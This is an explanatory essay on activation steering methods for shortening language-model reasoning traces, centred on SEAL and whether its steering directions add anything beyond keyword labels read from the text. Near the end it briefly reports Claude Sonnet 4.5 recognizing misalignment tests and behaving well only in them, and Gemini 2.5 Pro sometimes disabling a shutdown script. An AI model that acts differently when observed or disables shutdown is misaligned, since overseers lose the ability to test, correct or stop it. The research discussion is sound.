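# Do activation-based methods for shortening AI reasoning depend on labels read from the reasoning text?

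## What does it mean to shorten a model's reasoning through its activations?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. All the text before the final answer is its *reasoning trace*. Much of a trace may contribute nothing to the answer, so since 2025 several research groups have tried to shorten traces by editing the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it writes. These edits affect only a given run and don't retrain the model.

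### Long traces and overthinking

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes another pass through the whole network. When a model reasons before answering, the user waits for all of those passes, and whoever runs the model pays for them. The model also keeps stored results for every earlier token, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SEAL* that this memory use grows in proportion to the text's length and slows the work down. In their baseline runs, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model, wrote an average of 1,142 tokens for a grade-school word problem, 3,389 for a problem from a harder mathematics test and 6,856 for a programming task.

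Longer reasoning is worthwhile when it improves the answer. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) defines *overthinking* as generating additional reasoning tokens that bring no gain in performance. Here is an invented trace for a question about the price of twelve pens sold at three for £2.

> Twelve pens make four groups of three. Each group costs £2, so the total is 4 × £2 = £8.
>
> Wait, let me check that. 12 ÷ 3 = 4, and 4 × 2 = 8. Yes, £8.
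>
> Let me verify it another way. One pen costs two thirds of a pound, and twelve times two thirds is 8. So £8 again.
>
> Hmm, did the question say £2 for three pens or £2 for each pen? It said three for £2. The answer is £8.

Researchers usually split a trace at its blank lines and call each passage a *thought*. The first thought here solves the problem. The three rechecks after it take up most of the text and don't change the answer.

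The same pattern appears in real traces. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, examined 1,000 traces from Qwen3-1.7B, another small open model, focusing on paragraphs whose first sentence contains a marker of doubt such as "Wait" or "Hmm". In 42.6% of cases, the model would already have answered correctly if forced to stop just before the paragraph, and in 97% of those cases the check left the answer unchanged. So roughly four in ten doubt paragraphs only confirmed a correct answer. The others are harder to dismiss as redundant. In one trace on a competition geometry problem, the model computed an area of 624, noticed that the problem gave the area as 288, and concluded that its coordinates must be wrong. A method that removes every check will sometimes remove one that catches an error like this.

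The waste is clearest on easy questions. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* covers 14 models on simple queries and finds that turning reasoning on helps mainly the smallest, those with fewer than about four to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Questions with no solution can be worse. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that models tuned for reasoning tend to fall into loops of self-doubt when a problem lacks a necessary premise. Extra reasoning can also affect whether the answer is correct, a problem that *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) studies as "harmful overthinking".

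Even a problem that requires some work can have correct solutions of different lengths. Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, sampled four responses to each of 512 problems from each of several models. The shortest and longest correct responses to the same problem could differ by thousands of tokens. So the models already solved many of these problems briefly on some attempts.

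### Tokens, layers and activations

To see where the newer methods intervene, it helps to follow a token through the model. The text so far enters as a row of tokens, and the model turns each one into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer draws in information from earlier tokens, transforms the result, and adds its output to the vector it received. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of AI models, set out the arithmetic, which in simplified form is

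h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + output of layer ℓ

where h(ℓ) is the vector for one token after layer ℓ. That vector is the token's *activation* at that layer; many papers call it a hidden state. In Qwen3-1.7B it holds 2,048 numbers. After the last layer the model converts the activation of the newest token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

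The 2,048 numbers in the model's activations hold the information it has extracted from the text so far, and every later layer computes from them, though nobody can read them as a sentence. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models towards an organisation's values, explains that editing activations changes what a model does because they are the running representation from which it chooses its next token.

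These methods often edit the activation at the blank line that ends a thought. By that point the model has processed the whole thought, and the activation there directly affects which word starts the next one, such as "So" or "Wait".

### Steering directions

A *steering direction* is a vector that researchers add to activations, or remove from them, while the model writes, in order to change its behaviour. The usual way to compute one is the *difference in means*. Take a group of passages A that show the behaviour to encourage and a group B that show the behaviour to discourage. Record an activation for each passage at a chosen layer, average within each group, and subtract:

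v = mean(A) − mean(B)

Suppose that activations had two numbers instead of 2,048. Two thoughts that carry on with a solution have the activations (2, 1) and (4, 1), and two thoughts that recheck earlier work have (1, 3) and (1, 5). The averages are (3, 1) and (1, 4), so v is (2, −3). Adding v to the average rechecking activation, (1, 4), gives (3, 1), the average for carrying on. In a real model, individual activations scatter widely around their averages, so adding v doesn't move each one exactly to the other average, but the calculation is the same.

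Vitenko built one such direction from 297 correct traces. In each trace, he recorded the activations at two blank lines about equally far into the text, one just before a paragraph beginning with "Wait" and one just before an ordinary paragraph. The direction is the mean of the ordinary activations minus the mean of the "Wait" activations.

During a run, the method replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

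h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. The layers above compute from h′ exactly as they would have computed from h, and the probabilities at the end come out different. At a blank line, "Wait" may become less likely and "So" more likely. Since each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, one different opening word can send the whole passage after it another way.

Researchers differ over how often to add the vector and how strongly. Lu and colleagues add theirs at every token of the response. Vitenko's main method, which uses a direction he obtained differently, acts only at paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens. But on Qwen3-1.7B it adds a large vector, as long as the activation itself.

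A method can also remove part of an activation. *Reflection Steering* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the current activation lies along its direction for rechecking, then shrinks that part by a set fraction. An activation with little of this component hardly changes, whereas a fixed addition would shift every activation by the same amount. With this method, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, wrote 21.8% fewer reasoning tokens on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell by 0.1 of a percentage point. Some of those problems were also used to build the direction. On the 350 that were not, the model wrote 23.4% fewer reasoning tokens and its accuracy rose by 0.1 of a point.

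The subtraction captures every average difference between A and B, not only rechecking. Hu and colleagues warn that these differences can include the content of the reasoning, the position of the tokens and the length of the trace. If rechecks tend to come late, for example, v will partly encode lateness. Lu and colleagues note that the choice of groups, the positions where one records the activations and the rule for scaling them together determine the direction. When steering along v changes the behaviour, Barez and colleagues count that as evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, but not as an explanation of how the model produces it, because steering may disturb several things at once.

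A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations, such as whether a recheck is about to begin. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It learns without labels, though a person or a language model usually names each feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

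### Working on the text instead

A *text-only method* shortens a trace without using activations. It works on the prompt, the words of the output, or the probabilities of those words. The simplest is an instruction to stay within a certain number of tokens, though Hu and colleagues note that reasoning models often ignore such instructions as the trace gets longer. Vitenko describes several methods that act while the model writes. Budget forcing ends the reasoning early, or appends "Wait" to extend it. DEER has the model try an answer partway through and stops the trace if the model is confident enough in it. NoWait suppresses words associated with further reasoning, such as "Wait". A *token penalty* is milder than NoWait because it lowers the probability of chosen words without necessarily ruling them out.

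An *activation-based method* reads or changes the vectors inside a model, so it requires access to the model's internals. Hu and colleagues therefore ran their experiments on models with openly available weights. An instruction in a prompt works on any model that accepts text. Developers can also retrain a model to write less, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists training as a separate family of remedies from prompts, interventions during a run and changes to internal representations. Retraining alters the weights, so developers can't switch it off for the next question.

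Hu and colleagues argue for intervening on a model's activations because methods that act on its output control overall length without distinguishing what they cut. This criticism is fair for a token budget, which may end a trace in the middle of a necessary step. It is weaker for a penalty on "Wait", which also targets rechecking in particular, by discouraging a word associated with it.

The two families are more similar than their names suggest. Before computing v, someone has to decide which passages belong in A and which in B, and many of these methods base that decision on the words of the trace. SEAL, for example, sorts thoughts by keywords such as "Alternatively". A person or a program finds and labels the rechecking in the text before the activations are used. This raises the question of what the activations contribute if the groups come from reading the trace.

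An activation direction averaged over hundreds of rechecking passages may be only a convenient way to suppress the words used to identify them. If so, penalizing those words directly should save about as many tokens at the same accuracy. But the average might capture a feature of rechecking that no word list does, in which case the direction should reduce even checks that don't begin with any of those words. Activations might even reveal a kind of waste that no reader had noticed in the text. These possibilities predict different experimental results, so the question is about more than how to describe the methods.

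The answer bears on a dispute over whether interpretability, the study of how models work internally, speeds up AI capabilities. The post *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* argues that it does, by helping companies notice where their models are inefficient. Sceptics reply that nobody has yet used it for a major advance that would not have happened anyway. People cite the steering of reasoning as one example, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the ways interpretability improves what models can do.

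## How does a list of keywords become a steering direction?

SEAL, which Chen and colleagues released in April 2025, is a useful example because later groups have rebuilt it several times and its two steps are easy to separate. First, a program sorts the text of the traces using a list of 17 words and phrases. SEAL uses activations only in the second step, where it just averages and subtracts them.

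### Sorting the thoughts

Chen and colleagues start with the model they want to steer, for example DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They run it on 1,000 training problems from MATH, a collection of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and keep everything it writes. They cut each response at its blank lines, and a program labels every thought by these rules:

| Label | Opening word | Phrases anywhere in the thought |
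|---|---|---|
| Transition | Alternatively | think differently, another way, another approach, another method, another solution, another strategy, another technique |
| Reflection | Wait | let me check, make sure, verify, think again, hold on, seems right, 's correct, 's incorrect |
| Execution | any other | none of the above |

One keyword match is enough, and capitalization doesn't matter. Chen and colleagues built the list by looking at traces. Many rechecks open with "Wait" and many changes of approach with "Alternatively", but opening words alone missed too many cases, so they added phrases that often appear mid-thought. *ReflCtrl* (2025), a later method, splits the text at blank lines in the same way and uses a similar keyword search, but also checks the resulting labels against a language model's judgement.

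The invented trace about twelve pens shows how SEAL's rules work. The first thought works out the price and matches no keyword, so the program labels it execution. The second opens with "Wait", so the program labels it reflection. The third, "Let me verify it another way", matches a phrase in both the reflection and transition rows, which doesn't matter because SEAL later pools the two groups. The fourth begins "Hmm, did the question say £2 for three pens". Any reader would call it a recheck, but neither "Hmm" nor anything else in the thought is on the list, so the program labels it execution. Execution in SEAL therefore means that the program found no keyword, and the group that the method steers towards includes any rechecks the list missed.

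### Averaging and subtracting

For each labelled thought, Chen and colleagues record the activation at a blank line, at one chosen layer. SEAL's vector is the difference in means:

S = mean(execution) − mean(reflection and transition)

In the earlier example with two-number activations, the execution thoughts were at (2, 1) and (4, 1), so their average is (3, 1). If the thought at (1, 3) is a reflection and the one at (1, 5) is a transition, their average is (1, 4), and the formula gives S = (3, 1) − (1, 4) = (2, −3).

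SEAL calculates S once, in advance. Then, each time the model writes a blank line, SEAL adds αS to the activation at the chosen layer, normally with α = 1.0. An activation of (1, 3) moves to (3, 0), close to the execution average. SEAL doesn't use the keyword list at this stage. It looks only for blank lines and adds the same vector at each one. It therefore also moves an activation of (2, 1), which was already typical of execution, to (4, −2), farther from the rechecks than either of the execution thoughts in the sample.

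The example also shows the effect of a wrong label. Suppose the program labels a recheck with the activation (1, 4) as execution, as it would the "Hmm" thought. The execution average becomes (7/3, 2), and S becomes (4/3, −2), which points in the same direction as before but is only two thirds as long. So a missed recheck that resembles the ones the program caught shortens S without changing its direction, and a larger α would compensate. If the missed rechecks differ systematically from the caught ones, the direction of S will change too.

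Other researchers have changed the arithmetic and still found the effect. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, take the difference within each problem first and then average over problems, so every problem has equal weight. The original formula gives every thought equal weight, so long traces with many rechecks dominate. They also subtract in the opposite order, rescale the vector to length one and multiply it by −100. With traces from just 100 problems, their version of SEAL raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500, a test set of 500 problems, from 60.8% to 73.4%. *SWEET* (2026), a paper about models that rely on misleading features of a question, keeps the plain difference and a strength of 1.0, and builds the vector from 100 responses. SEAL still had the highest accuracy on the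 original questions among the four baselines in that comparison. A small set of traces, sorted by a program, therefore seems to be enough to build a useful vector.

### Which blank line belongs to a thought?

A blank line between two thoughts ends one and begins the next. In the pens trace, the first blank line falls between "so the total is 4 × £2 = £8" and "Wait, let me check that". Its activation goes into the reflection group if each thought's activation is taken from the blank line before the thought, and into the execution group if it is taken from the blank line after. The two conventions put a blank line's activation in different groups when the model switches from one kind of thought to the other, and in the same group otherwise.

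Accounts differ on where SEAL reads the activation. Zhuang and colleagues read it at the first token of each paragraph, and their illustration marks the blank line before "Wait". Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, say SEAL reads it at the blank line that ends each thought.

Chen and colleagues' wording supports treating the blank line as either the end of one thought or the start of the next. They write, when introducing their plots of activations, that the blank line's activation sums up the whole thought and determines the first token of the next one, which puts the blank line at the end. But they call it the "first token" of the thought when they define the vector, which puts it at the start. They describe steering at the end of each thought but add S at every blank line, so that description fits either convention.

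The vector S was more likely taken from the start of each thought than from the end, though the text doesn't settle it. The best evidence is the definition of S, which uses the word "first". The models' behaviour also supports this reading. Chen and colleagues observe that several execution thoughts usually follow each recheck. If the activations came from the ends of thoughts, the "reflection" activations would mostly come from moments when the model was about to get back to work, and we wouldn't expect steering away from them to prevent the next recheck. Yet steering with S does reduce rechecks. This argument isn't conclusive, because a vector taken from the ends of thoughts might still carry some general sense of calculation in progress.

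Where the activation is read affects what S represents. At the end of a recheck, the model has already processed "Wait" or "let me check", so the activation could differ from others just because those words are in the recent text. At the start, the model hasn't yet written the keyword that will get the thought labelled, so S would describe the state from which rechecks tend to come. That would be more useful for preventing rechecks and harder to attribute to the keywords themselves. It would also be noisier to measure, because a recheck may have been only one likely continuation. Zhuang and colleagues found that most keyword-marked breaks don't lead to the same behaviour when the model continues from them again.

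### What counting the labels showed

The reason for steering away from reflection and transition came from the reasoning text. Chen and colleagues counted labelled thoughts in the MATH-500 traces of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, separately for each level of difficulty and for right and wrong answers. Correct responses got longer as problems got harder, from an average of 1,534 tokens to 3,323. But at the same level of difficulty, traces that ended in a wrong answer contained many more thoughts of every kind than traces that ended in a right one. They attribute this increase largely to reflection and transition, because each of these tends to lead to several more execution thoughts.

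In one example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reaches the correct answer, 12, several times, but keeps rechecking and switching approach, falls into a loop and answers wrongly. The extra checking looks like the cause of the failure in that trace. The counts can't show that extra checking generally causes failure, because a model that is stuck on a problem will probably both check more and fail more, and even problems at the same difficulty level are not equally hard for a given model.

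Steering is the better test because it changes the number of rechecks while keeping the problems the same, and the results show that at least some of the extra thoughts were lowering accuracy. SEAL raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 67.0% to 78.0% and cut its average response from 4,526 tokens to 3,154. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 85.8% to 89.4% with about a fifth fewer tokens.

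The amount of harm depends on how the model picks its words. Those figures come from greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next token. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with sampling, where the model picks each token partly at random, and averaged three runs. The smaller model then scored 79.9% without steering and 81.6% with it. Its gain shrank from 11 points to 1.7, but it still wrote 26% fewer tokens. A plausible explanation is that small models get stuck in loops under greedy decoding, and that with sampling they escape many of these loops even without SEAL. On this evidence, the saving in tokens is more reliable than the gain in accuracy.

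### What the activations showed

Before building the vector, Chen and colleagues checked whether the three kinds of thought have different activations. They recorded the 1.5-billion-parameter model's activations at blank lines on MATH-500 and plotted them with t-SNE, which shows long vectors as points on a flat page and is designed to keep neighbouring vectors close together. They coloured each point by its keyword label.

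In the early layers, points of all three kinds were mixed together. At layer 20, execution points hardly overlapped with reflection and transition points. Reflection and transition points were closer to each other than to execution points, which supports pooling them into one group, as SEAL does.

The plot is weaker evidence than it may seem. t-SNE can exaggerate or hide the gaps between clusters, and Chen and colleagues claim only a qualitative difference. The colours also come from the keyword rules, so the plot shows that the activations track those labels, but it couldn't reveal a fourth kind of thought that the rules don't define. If the activations come from the ends of thoughts, as the text introducing the plot suggests, the model had already processed the keywords, so near-perfect separation would be unsurprising. A plot of activations known to come from just before each thought would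 be stronger evidence.

The layer to steer cannot be chosen by reading the reasoning text, so Chen and colleagues chose it by experiment. They extracted a vector from each of several layers, steered at that same layer and compared the results. Layers from the middle to the later part of the network worked best. Their explanation is that early layers deal mostly with individual tokens, middle layers combine these into broader concepts, and the last layers prepare the next word. They settled on layer 20 for the two small DeepSeek models, which have 28 layers, and on layer 55 of 64 for the larger QwQ-32B-Preview. Nguyen and colleagues, who rebuilt SEAL to compare it with their own steering method, used a different set of mathematics traces to choose layers and also chose layer 20 for both small models.

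The vector also transfers between subjects, which suggests that S can't be mainly about algebra or geometry. Chen and colleagues built two more vectors, one from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and one from the programming tasks of LiveCodeBench, and compared them with the MATH vector on both tests. On programming, the smaller model solved 23.8% of tasks with the vector made from programming traces and 28.5% with the MATH vector. The MATH vector also did better for the smaller model on GSM8K and for the larger model on programming. Only the larger model on GSM8K did better with the GSM8K vector, by 0.2 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the MATH vector's advantage to the greater variety of problems in MATH.

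### How much the choice of keywords matters

If S depended closely on the wording of the list, shortening the list should make S less effective. Chen and colleagues tested SEAL on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with only the opening words, "Wait" and "Alternatively", and then with only the phrases. Each cell shows accuracy and the average number of tokens.

| Rules used | MATH-500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
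|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 67.0%, 4,526 | 74.1%, 2,015 | 18.5%, 8,205 |
| Opening words only | 78.0%, 3,115 | 81.7%, 999 | 25.3%, 7,119 |
| Phrases only | 75.6%, 3,522 | 80.4%, 1,210 | 23.5%, 7,466 |
| Both | 78.0%, 3,153 | 82.0%, 999 | 28.5%, 6,923 |

In mathematics, adding the 15 phrases to the two opening words brings no improvement on MATH-500 and almost none on GSM8K. The phrases seem to help in programming, where the model solves about 13 more of the 400 tasks with the full list than with the opening words alone, but that is a small difference from one run of one model.

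Chen and colleagues conclude that the rules needn't be precise as long as they capture the main idea of reflection and transition. This is believable because of how averages work. Without the phrases, the program moves every recheck that opens some other way into the execution group. If those rechecks have activations much like those of the other rechecks, they shorten S a little without changing its direction.

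The results in the same table are also consistent with the suspicion that the direction merely suppresses the words used to find it, since "Wait" and "Alternatively" are enough to build it. The phrases-only row is some evidence against this, because steering still recovers most of the benefit even though thoughts that open with "Wait" but contain no listed phrase go into the execution group. But a thought like "Wait, let me check that" matches both sets of rules, so many of the thoughts in the phrases-only reflection group may still open with "Wait". A cleaner experiment would remove every thought that opens with "Wait" or "Alternatively" and build S from the rest. Chen and colleagues also compared SEAL with a token penalty on such words.

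### Which way to push, and how hard

To see which part of the vector matters, Chen and colleagues steered the 7-billion-parameter model away from different kinds of thought at the blank lines. Its unsteered accuracy on MATH-500 was 85.8%. Accuracy rose to 88.6% when they weakened reflection alone, 87.8% when they weakened transition alone, and 89.4% when they weakened both, as SEAL normally does. Weakening execution instead reduced accuracy to 65.0% on MATH-500 and from 44.5% to 27.5% on programming tasks.

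So the direction of steering matters a great deal, and the keyword labels were good enough to tell the helpful direction from the harmful one. The experiment did not test a random vector of the same length as S or a vector computed after shuffling the labels among the thoughts. Without these controls, it is hard to tell how much of the 3.6-point gain is due to this particular direction. The same doubt applies much less to the fall of more than 20 points, because it is so large.

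The strength of the push, α, also matters. As Chen and colleagues raised it, the number of reflection and transition thoughts fell, but having the fewest didn't always give the best accuracy, because some of the checks were useful. Even at the standard strength, QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on the harder MATH-500 problems fell from 86.6% to 85.5%, while it wrote about 17% fewer tokens.

Nguyen and colleagues tuned the steering strength for each model on held-out problems and chose 1.0 for four of their six intact models and 0.5 for the other two. Most of their tests used pruned models, from which they had deleted some of the weights to save computation. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with half its weights removed, SEAL lowered accuracy on hard MATH-500 problems from 65.5% to 63.0%. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen version, pruned by the same amount, SEAL raised accuracy from 82.4% to 84.4%.

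## What exactly is claimed when the discovery is said to come from the text?

SEAL finds rechecks with a list of keywords. Whether this means that the discovery came from reading, and that the activations only put it into practice, depends on which discovery one means. A method for shortening traces can make three contributions. The *category* is the idea that models do something recognizable as rechecking. The *diagnosis* is the finding that much of this rechecking wastes tokens or leads to wrong answers. The *lever* is a way to reduce it. In the trace about twelve pens, the category is the recheck, the diagnosis is that three rechecks left the answer at £8, and the lever could be a steering direction, a token penalty or a request to check only once.

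Researchers who read and counted what models wrote had published both the category and the diagnosis before SEAL came out in April 2025.

### Overthinking and thought-switching before SEAL

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) described overthinking in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, published in December 2024. (Their first author is Xingyu Chen; Runjin Chen led SEAL.) They used a language model to split each response into "solutions", stretches of text that each state an answer. Asked for 2 plus 3, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens, although it had reached 5 after the first 39. Across three sets of mathematics problems, the first solution was correct in more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer. That first solution generally took up less than 60% of the tokens. These figures are from a revision of early 2025, which also predates SEAL.

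They then used GPT-4o to group the solutions by strategy and looked through the outputs. The second solution often rechecked the first by the same method, while the third tended to try a new method. This is close to SEAL's distinction between reflection and transition.

They also shortened the reasoning by training QwQ-32B-Preview to prefer trimmed versions of its own responses, which kept the first correct solution and one further solution that confirmed it. On MATH-500, the average response fell from 2,408 tokens to 1,331, and accuracy went from 93.0% to 92.8%. When the training examples kept only the first correct solution, responses fell to 1,016 tokens but accuracy dropped to 91.0%. The two versions differ by nine problems out of 500, which is only weak evidence that one recheck is worth keeping.

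*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, January 2025), by many of the same researchers, studies what they call *underthinking*, when a model drops one approach for another too soon. They first read traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and collected expressions, such as "alternatively", that signal a change of approach. A language model then searched other traces for such expressions and classified each one as marking a real change or as only a habit of style. On problems from AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, wrong responses were on average 225% longer than right ones and contained 418% more changes of approach.

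As with SEAL's counts, frequent switching might only mean that the model was stuck. Wang and colleagues tried to rule this out by giving two other models the correct answer and asking whether each abandoned thought could have led to it. More than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one thought that passed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judging models also passed about 18% of thoughts known to be wrong. If such errors were independent, a response with ten wrong thoughts would have an 87% chance of containing at least one that passed.

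Their experiment with a token penalty is better evidence. The penalty subtracts 3 from the logits of words like "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each thought, which cuts the odds of choosing one to about a twentieth. QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, it rose only from 83.1% to 83.7%. So switching does seem to cause some failures, mostly on very hard problems, and the researchers showed this without examining activations.

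Chen and colleagues credit both studies, along with *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* (2024), with identifying the flaws that SEAL is meant to fix. The Certaindex paper uses a model's certainty about its answer as a sign of how near it is to finishing. Chen and colleagues cite it for the finding that models often reach the right answer early and carry on. They also took their main comparison, the token penalty, from Wang and colleagues. SEAL added fairly little at the level of the text: a keyword scheme that covers reflection and transition together, and new counts for a small model.

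After SEAL, researchers continued to diagnose wasted reasoning from model outputs. *SmartSwitch* (2025) treats thoughts of under 100 tokens as a sign of premature switching and again finds more of it on harder problems and in wrong answers. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* starts from output length and extends the study of overthinking beyond mathematics and science. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) measures both faults in one test. Its results show the risk of treating brevity as the goal. Llama-3.3-70B, which writes no separate reasoning trace, scored 92.8% on the easy questions but 8.8% on the hard ones.

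### The argument in premises

The case against the activations goes further than this history. Set out in full, it runs:

1. People find the categories and assign the labels by reading text.
2. Researchers compute the steering direction from those labels.
3. A text-only method using the same labels would save about as many tokens at the same accuracy.
4. The direction carries nothing beyond the words used to find it.
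5. Therefore the activations add no insight of their own.

The first two premises describe how SEAL works, and researchers who use activations make the same point about their own field. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier methods for often relying on human-defined, word-level concepts. Their method, RISE, trains a sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, so the argument in this form doesn't apply to it.

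For SEAL, the first two premises and the dates show that people learned about wasteful rechecking from text. The activations could still add insight, because a direction that depends on labels can contain information the labels lack.

The premise about savings and the premise about information are also separate. If SEAL's direction suppresses rechecks that open with "Hmm", which its keyword list misses, then it carries more information than the keywords. But if such rechecks are rare, a penalty on "Wait" would save about as many tokens. The direction might instead only make "Wait" and "Alternatively" less likely, and so contain no broader idea of rechecking. It might still save more tokens than a uniform penalty if its effect is stronger in some contexts than in others.

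The claim that activations brought no practical benefit therefore requires only the premise about savings. The claim that they brought no insight requires the premise about information and an unstated premise that researchers learned nothing else of interest from the activations.

### Objections and replies

Every supervised probe is trained on labels from outside the model, but its findings can still be informative because a probe can generalize past its labels. For example, a probe trained on SEAL's keyword labels might group the mislabelled "Hmm" thought from the pens trace with the rechecks because their activations are similar. The probe would then classify that thought correctly even though its label was wrong.

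This is a good reason to look beyond the first two premises. But it doesn't show that activations work better than reading, because a list of 17 keywords is easy to beat. A fairer comparison is with a language model that reads the text, which would also call the "Hmm" thought a recheck. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, review evidence that reading is hard to beat when one already knows what to look for. In a test on 500 concepts, prompting a language model to say whether a text contained a concept worked better than using a sparse autoencoder. Simple classifiers trained directly on activations also beat the autoencoder, so the result doesn't show that activation-based methods in general work worse than reading.

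Peng and colleagues explain such results by distinguishing tasks where the concept is an input, known beforehand, from tasks where it is an output that the method has to find. They think sparse autoencoders are most useful for the second kind, and add that a familiar concept can still be "unknown" if nobody knew it was the answer to the question at hand. SEAL takes reflection as an input. Double-checking fits the description of an unknown concept, because it was already familiar but how much of a model's output it took up was news in December 2024. Counting solutions in the text was enough to discover this.

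A second objection is that a fix can be new even when the problem was already known, because knowing what is wrong with a model doesn't tell anyone how to fix it. When Wang and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-R1 to finish every idea before moving on, its use of switching words fell only from 13.8 to 12.0 per response, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 72.4%. The token penalty reduced switching words to 5.7 and raised accuracy to 74.8%.

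Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case where researchers derived an intervention from activations. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%. The model had become good at recognizing tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a steering direction for this awareness, built from a single contrasting pair of prompts, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They already had the concept of test awareness, but intervening on the activations revealed misaligned behaviour that the usual tests had missed.

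I think this objection refutes the claim that activations are useless once the labels come from text, but it doesn't change how the discovery was made. A token penalty and a training method for controlling reasoning length also existed before SEAL, so SEAL's contribution is whatever it achieves beyond them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team applies the same standard. It separates contributions to understanding from contributions to method, and says that comparing a new method with simpler baselines is crucial. The team has also fixed an unwanted behavior without examining activations. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, the team read its reasoning, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it, and made the prompt clearer. The model then complied every time.

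The objection I find hardest to dismiss is that nobody can tell from a trace that later layers separate rechecks from ordinary work better than early ones do. That is a fact about the model, even though a reader supplied the word "recheck". RISE gives the objection some support with a different method. After training their sparse autoencoder, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 label the thoughts as reflection, backtracking (their name for a switch of approach) or other. The features most active on each kind were generally better separated in later layers, with a slight decline close to the end. Reflection and backtracking overlapped with each other more than either did with the rest, as they had in SEAL.

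So the claim that activations add no insight is too strong, but the insight they add is modest. An engineer can tell from the layer where to steer, but not which rechecks are unnecessary, which is the information most needed to shorten traces.

### What would have happened without the activations?

Comparing what researchers can achieve with and without access to activations would make the dispute more concrete. For a fair comparison, two teams would use the same model, problems and labels, and have equal time to tune their methods. One team could use only prompts, output words and their probabilities, while the other could also use activations. Suppose that the model writes 4,000 tokens by default, 3,000 with the first team's best token penalty and 2,800 with the second team's steering, all at the same accuracy. Steering saves 1,200 tokens compared with the default, but access to activations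 accounts for only the 200 saved beyond the token penalty.

The result matters for the view that interpretability speeds up AI capabilities. If the two teams did equally well, SEAL would be a poor example of such a speed-up, because companies could have had the savings anyway. If the team with activations did better, the extra savings would support the view, though they might come more from access to the model's internals than from understanding them, since averaging two groups of activations requires very little theory. The strongest support would come from a team that used activations to find a kind of waste nobody had noticed in the text.

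Published opinion is divided on whether interpretability research leads to capability gains. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, judged that work on interpreting particular networks had been "counterfactually responsible for very few capability gains". They warned that this could change, since tools good enough to help with safety would probably help with capabilities too. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* looks at "Hungry Hungry Hippos", a model design that drew on interpretability findings. The case study's author doubts that the design will become the state of the art but takes it as evidence that understanding models can lead to better ones.

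*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* argues that interpretability helps companies notice inefficiencies. SEAL identified the inefficiency it targets by reading reasoning traces, so even a large advantage for its steering direction would not make it an example of what the post describes.

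## Where do other methods get their labels?

SEAL takes its labels from a list of 17 words and phrases, and several other methods for shortening traces work almost exactly the same way. Others sort traces by their length or by the prompt that produced them, so the criticism that activations only put into practice what someone read in the text doesn't apply to every method.

### Four points where text can enter

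Someone first has to choose the categories. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) chose theirs by noting how 100 traces from DeepSeek-R1 differed from 100 answers from GPT-4o, which doesn't write long traces.

Then a person or program has to sort examples into the categories. SEAL and *ReflCtrl* match keywords. *ThinkEdit* (Sun, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts tokens and ignores the words. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2025) avoids sorting by having the model being steered write the wordy traces and GPT-4o write the concise ones.

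Researchers must also decide where in the model to steer and how strongly. They can do this without reading the traces by comparing accuracy and token count across settings. Hu and colleagues instead choose layers by counting signs of reflection in the text. In *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) present CREST, which uses keyword labels to choose which parts of the model to steer.

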